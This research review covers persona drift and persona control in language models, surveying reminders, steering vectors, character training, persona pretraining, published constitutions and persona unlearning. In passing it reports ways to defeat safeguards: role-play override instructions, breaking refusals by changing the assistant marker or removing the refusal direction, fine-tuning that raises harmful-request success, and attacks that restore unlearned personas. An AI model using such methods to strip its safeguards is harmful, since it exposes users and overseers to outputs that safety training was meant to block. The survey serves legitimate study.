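The persona was still in the text the models could read, since the longest conversations had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens and every model could read at least 131,000. One explanation is that the persona gets less attention as the text grows. To compute the next token, a model assigns a weight to every earlier token, and these weights add up to 1. If all tokens counted equally, a persona of 200 tokens would have 20% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.3% in a text of 60,000. Real weights are far from equal, but the total is still divided among more and more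 tokens. Kenneth Li and others proposed this explanation in 2024, after finding significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes their experiment.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that task conversations damaged the persona more than interviews of equal length, so length can't fully explain the loss. An interviewer's questions keep prompting the model to answer as Lestat, whereas a request for shortbread only calls for a recipe. Each plain recipe in the history is then another example of how this speaker talks. *The Assistant Axis* found that writing and coding tasks keep a model close to its default persona, and they may also pull an assigned character towards it.

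Fifty requests for books, which are the clerk's job to handle, are therefore a bigger risk to the persona than fifty questions about the clerk's life.

### Reminding the model

The obvious remedy is to repeat the persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about a day at school. After every four turns, four models that couldn't see the persona rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 54.

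The researchers compared three kinds of reminder: the complete persona, two sentences telling the model to remember it, and an instruction tailored to the student's recent behaviour. For the last, another model compared each symptom's current rating with its rating after the first four turns and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply. Some versions gave reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24, and others gave one whenever the total rating had moved by more than about 4.3 points.

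| Reminder | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Slower decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Complete persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, current models lost nearly three-quarters of the symptoms within 14 replies of their own. Some of this decline may be natural, since a student who has finished describing a bad lesson may have fewer symptoms to show. But the reminders slowed the decline, so the students evidently still had symptoms to show.

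Reminding the model of its persona only after it drifted had no clear advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. Reminders also had only a brief effect. In the four turns after a reminder containing the complete persona, the score rose by 0.8 points on average, whereas it fell by 5.2 points over stretches without a reminder. Repeating the persona five times instead of three made little difference to the overall decline.

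The tailored instruction did much better. Most of its remaining loss came before turn 8, when no reminder had yet appeared, so giving the first one earlier might help. The 87% probably overstates how well the method works, because the model that wrote the instructions was given ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score and could target what the judges would count. A fairer test would also rate something the instructions never mentioned, such as the student's vocabulary.

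It is also unclear whether reminders help because of their persona text. *ContextEcho* (2026) inserted a reminder of about 78 tokens once into long coding sessions. The model's compliance on four formatting tests rose by 8.1 percentage points, but a message with the same structure and no persona worked just as well. Formatting tests are weak evidence about character, but Leins and colleagues did not test a persona-free message, and any interruption might have restored some of the student's symptoms.

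Reminders also bring back the problem of overuse. If the whole persona appears just before each reply, the model tends to use every fact in it. The clerk would stay a clerk but might mention the bookstore, the sisters and the indifference to fashion in every answer. Tailored instructions avoid this in principle, because they can be used to reduce a behaviour as well as increase it.

Retrieving a few relevant facts each turn is another compromise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest also retrieving only the relevant parts of the conversation, which would keep the text short, but did not test this. Leins and colleagues cite a system by Deng and others that stores different kinds of persona knowledge separately and corrects failures, and that substantially improved stability in long stories. Retrieval seems best suited to facts. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term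 LLM Persona Consistency* (2026) distinguishes remembering from remaining the same persona, which also requires a stable style and stable limits. A bookstore clerk persona can retrieve the fact that it works in a bookstore every time and still lose the clerk's style.

The same distinction affects how designers should test for drift. *SPASM* (2026) asks a model fixed questions about its persona before each turn, in a separate call that leaves the conversation unchanged, and measures how far its answers drift from its first ones. This would detect when a model playing a bookstore clerk forgets the bookstore. But according to earlier work that Leins and colleagues describe, models can keep answering direct questions in character while the persona fades from their spontaneous behaviour. A designer who relied on such questions could therefore think the persona was intact after customers had stopped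 noticing it.

### A fixed text with a varying influence

In each of these cases the persona's text stays the same, but its influence varies with the user's last message, the partner's mood or the number of recipes in the history. The selection framework described earlier allows for this, because the probability of each persona state depends on the conversation as well as on the written persona. A designer who measures the effect of an edit only in an empty conversation therefore does not know its effect in other conversations.

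Saved prefixes offer a way to measure the rest. The two-answer test compares a model's leaning under two prompts that differ in one attribute. With a prefix h added, the effect becomes

d(h) = z(q, P₁, h) − z(q, P₂, h).

Suppose changing "bookstore" to "bakery" gives a d of 4 at the start and 1 after fifty requests for recipes. The edit then multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 55 at the start, but by less than 3 after the requests. The prefix should be the same for both prompts and shouldn't mention the clerk's workplace, because if the clerk has already talked about books for an hour, those replies conflict with the new word "bakery".

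## Training or steering the persona inside the model

The rest of a conversation can weaken the influence of a persona written in the prompt. Steering changes the model's internal state while it replies, and training changes its weights, so neither depends on a persona text keeping its influence over a hundred rounds. Both also challenge Kane and Schubert's argument, because a persona in the weights doesn't have to be opaque or unpredictable if a developer can choose which traits the weights produce and check the result.

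### Persona vectors

*Persona vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes the usual way to steer a trait. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026) applies the same steps to the Big Five traits.

Suppose the designer wants an outgoing bookstore clerk. A strong language model reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for outgoing replies and the other discouraging them. It also writes forty questions that could bring out the trait and instructions for scoring the answers. The model to be steered then answers twenty of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of answers, as with the directions found in OLMo-3.

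The designer can now discard the prompts. While the model talks to customers, a program adds a multiple of the vector at the layer where it works best:

h ← h + α v.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Feng and colleagues tested this on the other twenty questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each reply expressed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
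|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering with a vector does change the persona, but the size of the effect depends on the trait. The default persona already scores so high on dependability that the vector can hardly raise the score. The vector also barely changes self-interest, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. Raising α from 1 to 2 increases nervousness more than raising it from 0 to 1. A designer therefore has to measure the effect of α separately for each trait.

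The same vector can measure how far the current activations point towards the trait, as the Assistant Axis does for the default persona. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Character Training* that Chen and others used their vectors to monitor traits as well as steer them, including during fine-tuning. A developer could use this to detect that the clerk is becoming sycophantic during training, before customers encounter it.

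It is harder to predict from the vector how well steering will work. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 different behaviours. The separation between examples with and without a behaviour had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how strongly the steered model showed that behaviour. To find out how well steering works, designers have to steer the model and read its replies.

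### Adding and subtracting traits

Because persona vectors are lists of numbers, a designer can combine them:

h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ.

If the vectors were all at right angles, each α would change the activations along only one trait. Feng and colleagues found this was only approximately true. The vectors for nervous and careless, for example, pointed in somewhat similar directions, perhaps because the two traits often occur together in text.

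Suppose these two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding one unit of nervousness then also moves the activations 0.3 units towards carelessness. To move by 1 along nervousness and 0 along carelessness, the designer needs multipliers a and b such that

a + 0.3b = 1 and 0.3a + b = 0.

The solution is a ≈ 1.10 and b ≈ −0.33, so the designer should add a little more nervousness and subtract some carelessness. This corrects the activations exactly, but it corrects the behaviour only to the extent that behaviour follows the activations.

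Feng and colleagues turned a 44-item personality questionnaire into scenarios and scored the steered model's responses. For most traits, the correlation between score and α was above 0.9. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

They also had the model choose the multipliers by predicting an adjustment between −2 and 2 for each trait before each reply, based on the persona and the conversation. In one scenario, Marcus, an overwhelmed food-truck owner, is invited to join a local association. The ordinary model's reply was calm, while the steered model's reply included the phrase "just trying to keep my head above water". Across six models, a judge preferred the steered replies 73% to 91% of the time overall, but only 48% to 61% for depth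 and relevance of information.

Part of the gain may come from working out that Marcus should sound overwhelmed, rather than from the steering itself. Giving the unsteered model the same adjustments in words would help test this. This version also has the model set the traits instead of the designer, although a log of the multipliers would record its settings.

### Traits and characters

Steering can match good prompts and even fine-tuning when the target is a single trait. On PersonalityBench, a set of about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait, Feng and colleagues' steering method averaged 9.60 in Llama 3 8B, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning, 8.39 for a prompt with one adjective, and 9.43 for a prompt with a fuller description of the trait.

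The single adjective did badly only on neuroticism and openness. On the other three traits it averaged 9.49, compared with 9.47 for steering. An older steering method averaged 8.20, so a designer would do better with a well-written paragraph than with the wrong steering method.

Bas and Novak found much larger differences between kinds of behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored how closely the replies fitted the target, from 0 to 100.

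| Target | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply the facts that make up an identity. That seems likely, since *The Assistant Axis* found that steering could make Qwen claim to have lived a human life, but the researchers had no way to choose São Paulo as its birthplace. Similarly, a "bookstore clerk" vector might produce a helpful shop assistant without determining what the shop sells.

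The exact ranking is less certain. When Bas and Novak tried different steering strengths, character types reached higher peaks than personality traits, the reverse of the order in the table. Public figures did worst in both comparisons. They also steered at only one layer of one fairly small model.

Steering also made the replies less relevant and coherent than prompting did. Average relevance was 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompts, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. Both fell steadily as the steering became stronger. Feng and colleagues, who adjusted the strength to the situation, found almost no loss on two tests of knowledge and truthfulness.

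*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports similar results from comparing prompts and steering at three levels of detail. Steering matched or beat prompts at the coarsest level but did much worse at the two finer ones, and adding examples improved the prompts further. Training a vector directly from data worked better than subtracting averages, but still did worse than prompting overall. A designer could reasonably steer a clerk persona to be warmer, but would have more trouble steering it to be warm towards children and brisk with sales representatives.

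### Character training

Character training uses a written description of a persona to change a model's weights. Companies had done this for some time before Maiya and colleagues published an open version. They trained 11 personas into each of three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The personas included a sarcastic, a poetic, a loving and a deliberately malicious one.

For each persona they wrote a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. One statement in the humorous constitution begins "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered many user prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, while the model in training answered the same prompts without it. This gave pairs of replies, y⁺ in character and y⁻ out of character. Training on such pairs, known as direct preference optimization, mainly reduces

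L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here x is the user's prompt, π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before training, β sets how far π may diverge from π₀, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the reply in character becomes more likely, or the other reply less likely, than it was before training. After training on enough pairs, the model replies in character without a constitution in its prompt.

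In the next stage the model writes about itself. It answers ten prompts, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, a thousand times each, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then train it on these 12,000 texts to teach it details of the character that the constitution leaves out. For instance, a model trained to be nonchalant described "Llama" as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

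This second stage brings back some of the opacity that the constitution removed, because nobody wrote the additional details and few designers will read 12,000 transcripts to find them. But like a generated event schema, the transcripts exist before deployment, so a designer can at least search them.

To see what had changed, Maiya and colleagues asked each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, then had another model guess from the reply which trait it had chosen. They used 25,000 such replies to rank about 150 traits by how often a model preferred them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the same description produced similar characters in different models. Zhou and colleagues, who measured something quite different, found that the effects of prompt attributes in one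 model did little to predict their effects in another.

Maiya and colleagues also tested how easily users could make the model drop its character. They added instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self, and used a classifier to identify the persona from the reply. Models with only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like the default assistant. Steering preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the easiest to recognize on average.

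In another test, the original model gave the first reply in its usual voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model gave the next reply. A classifier identified the personas with an F1 score (1 is perfect) between 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages of training, and between 0.66 and 0.84 after the first stage alone. Training on the self-descriptions therefore helped the model express its persona in a conversation that had started without it.

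A judge also rated the trained characters more coherent than prompted ones in 57% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the model, and more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94%. When a user suggested that vaccines were a way for doctors to make money, the steered sarcastic model produced a long run of capitals and hyphenated words, while the trained one gave a readable sarcastic answer. But the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, whose replies had served as training examples, so it may have favoured its own style.

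Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability except in the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. Their results are slightly less favourable, since Qwen's score on a truthfulness test fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 for both benevolent personas they tested. Its score on a common-sense reasoning test rose by about ten points. Designers should check for such changes even when the new character is harmless.

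A designer can also adjust a trained character without training it again. Maiya and colleagues used a method that stores the change to the weights separately, as a set of numbers ΔW called an adapter. Two adapters can be scaled and added like persona vectors:

W′ = W + a₁ΔW₁ + a₂ΔW₂.

Researchers in 2026 trained adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits and found that they could strengthen, reverse and combine the traits this way. Each adapter affected its own trait most, but all had side effects. Even a control adapter, trained on a description that specified no change in any trait, made a model apologize more often for mistakes it hadn't made. In a small 15-turn test, a system prompt's effect on openness faded while an adapter's effect persisted.

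### A persona from the start of training

Post-training has to build a character from whatever pre-training supplied. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added the character they wanted to the pre-training data. They wrote a constitution, and another model used it to add short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents. Half of these documents were chosen for harmful content, and the other half were harmless. Each comment followed a special marker for the assistant. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

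Minder and colleagues trained models of 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The pre-training data included the comments throughout for some models, only near the end for others, and not at all for the rest. All the models then received the same post-training, in which the assistant answered users in the character of the comments. Minder and colleagues call this step persona binding because it ties the assistant to the character from pre-training.

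Comments had the strongest effect on values when models saw them from the start of training. In moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, these models chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than models that saw comments only near the end. The difference was only about 4 points in smaller models with less training. Models that saw comments early ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while those that saw them late preferred learning and creativity. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones at making models resist attempts to extract harmful answers.

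The improvement on the dilemmas depended on binding, which means post-training the assistant on answers given in character. When post-training used ordinary answers instead, most of the additional benefit disappeared because the assistant didn't use the character already in its weights.

Such a character can partly survive the removal of related post-training data. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Models that hadn't seen the comments in pre-training never cited that article, but models that had seen them from the start still cited it 21% as often as after full post-training. This persistence is useful to developers who want values to last, but it makes those values harder to revise by changing only the post-training data.

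Refusals were more fragile than values. Changing the marker before the assistant's turn, or removing the internal direction for refusal, broke every model's resistance to harmful requests. Further training on chemistry texts raised the success rate of one set of such requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding one earlier safety example for every twenty chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

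Minder and colleagues measured values by the probabilities that the models gave to prepared answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse in free conversation. The results may differ in a large commercial model. Editing the persona is also very expensive, because changing the constitution properly means pre-training the model again.

### Constitutions and model specifications

The largest developers now publish documents describing the character they train for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its general Claude models. Anthropic gives it a crucial role in training and calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document to generate training data and rank responses.

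OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar document for the company's models. The Model Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor businesses that build on a model can override, and defaults, which they can. Tone and style are defaults, so a designer could still turn the assistant into a taciturn bookstore clerk. The clerk would then have two written personas, the designer's prompt and the developer's specification, and how well they fit together would depend on the weights.

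These documents partly answer the criticism that such personas are opaque, because anyone can read what the default persona is supposed to be like. That was not possible for a vector learned from Twitter users or for an assistant trained only on examples of good replies. But a model's behaviour can still differ from the text, because the model does not look up the document as a program looks up its settings.

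Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and gives several reasons why its models don't fully match it. Training may lag behind a new version of the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. No training can cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new cases.

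OpenAI has measured compliance with its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations that test 225 of its clauses. In one, the system is "HaikuBot", which must always reply with a single haiku. A user asks for three, and the correct reply is still one. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

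| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These models are no longer OpenAI's newest. The older ones were also trained for earlier versions of the document, which partly explains their lower scores. The model that did the grading scored highest, so the grading may be biased towards its own replies. Guo and Wolfe advise against reading much into the absolute figures, because the test weights trivial and important clauses equally and doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs. It also contains no trick prompts. Still, a designer who predicted these models' behaviour from the whole Model Spec would have been wrong in roughly one to three of every ten test conversations.

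### Removing a persona

A developer may also want to make sure a model never takes on a certain persona, whatever a prompt asks for. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li and colleagues try to remove five personas from the weights: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil.

They had each model answer the same questions under a prompt for the unwanted persona and a prompt for a desirable counterpart, such as respectful instead of impolite. Subtracting the average activations gave a persona vector, v̂, scaled to length 1. Rather than subtract this vector at every reply, they trained the weights so that a prompt for the unwanted persona no longer moved the activations along it. For question i, let sᵢ be the position along v̂ just before the model replies to the unwanted prompt, and cᵢ the original model's position under the counterpart prompt. Training reduces the average of

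max(sᵢ − cᵢ + m, 0),

where m is a safety margin. A second term keeps the rest of the activations pointing the same way as under the counterpart prompt, so that the model still has a sensible answer to give.

The table shows how well this worked in Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 100 means the replies showed no sign of the persona even though the prompt requested it, and 0 means the persona dominated. For the last column, another model made five attempts per question to bring the persona back, and only the most successful attempt counted.

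| Persona | Original model | After unlearning | After unlearning, best of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100 | 99.0 |

The evil persona scored 91.5 under attack. Suppression also lasted through five-turn conversations. For the impolite persona, it carried over from English training to Chinese, French, Spanish and German. Results in other models were more mixed. Sycophancy scored 79.6 in Qwen3.5 9B and 77.9 in Gemma 4 12B, even without an attack.

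Unlearning lowered Llama's average on four tests of general ability from 68.7 to between 63.8 and 65.8, depending on the persona. Cruder methods could appear to work when they had failed. In an early trial on the impolite persona, one of them reached a forgetting score of 73.7, but the quality of its replies was 1.1 out of 100. The model had stopped being impolite only because it could hardly produce an answer at all.

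A system prompt that asks the clerk to be polite gives no comparable protection, since a later message can ask for the opposite. The result also suggests that developers have some control over personas in the weights. After training, prompts could elicit almost no rudeness or apathy, but a persistent user could still elicit some sycophancy and hallucination, perhaps partly because the default assistant already tends toward them.

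### Prompting, steering and training compared

The table lists the direct comparisons and the practical differences. "No figure" means the studies named in that row give no measurement for that cell.

| | Prompt | Steering | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an edit | Change the text | Extract a vector (200 examples in Bas and Novak) or change its multiplier | Generate new data and train again (12,000 transcripts plus reply pairs in Maiya and colleagues) |
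| What a designer can inspect | The full text | Traits for which someone has found a vector | The description and the training data |
| Single traits, PersonalityBench score (Feng and colleagues) | 8.39 to 9.43 | 9.60 | 9.61 |
| Public figures, score out of 100 (Bas and Novak) | 89.1 | 51.4 | No figure |
| Staying in character when told to stop role-playing (Maiya and colleagues) | Often failed | Held in two of three models | Best on average |
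| Staying in character after a reply in the default voice, F1 score (Maiya and colleagues) | No figure | No figure | 0.86 to 0.95 |

For traits, the methods perform similarly enough that a designer could choose by convenience. A vector or adapter lets the designer adjust its strength in small steps, which is an advantage. Training did better in *R2A*, where the habit had to depend on the situation.

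Prompts have worked better than training for facts, though there is little evidence on training. In the trial of therapy chatbots, the experts' scripts gave more control when they were put in the prompt than when they were trained into the weights. The fine-tuned agents in *PICon* did badly on biographical questions. However, neither study compared the two methods under equal conditions.

The clerk's facts would probably be harder to edit if they were in the weights. To move the clerk to a bakery, the designer only has to replace a word in a prompt, but with a trained persona the designer would have to produce new examples, train again and check that the clerk no longer mentions books. Old material may linger, as the constitution article did after it was removed from post-training.

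Resistance to users is useful only if the designer wants it. A customer shouldn't be able to talk a sarcastic clerk into being cruel, but one whose father has just died might reasonably ask the clerk to stop joking. Maiya and colleagues count a model that stays sarcastic after such a request as a success. They test whether a model keeps its character when asked to drop it, whereas Li and colleagues test whether a model refuses to adopt a forbidden one. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

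A designer can combine methods. The clerk's patience could come from training and the bookstore from the prompt. The patience would then last through a long day of requests, and moving the clerk to the bakery would still only require changing one line of the prompt. The comparisons in the table tested each method separately, so they don't show whether a trained temperament makes a model better or worse at using the facts it is given.
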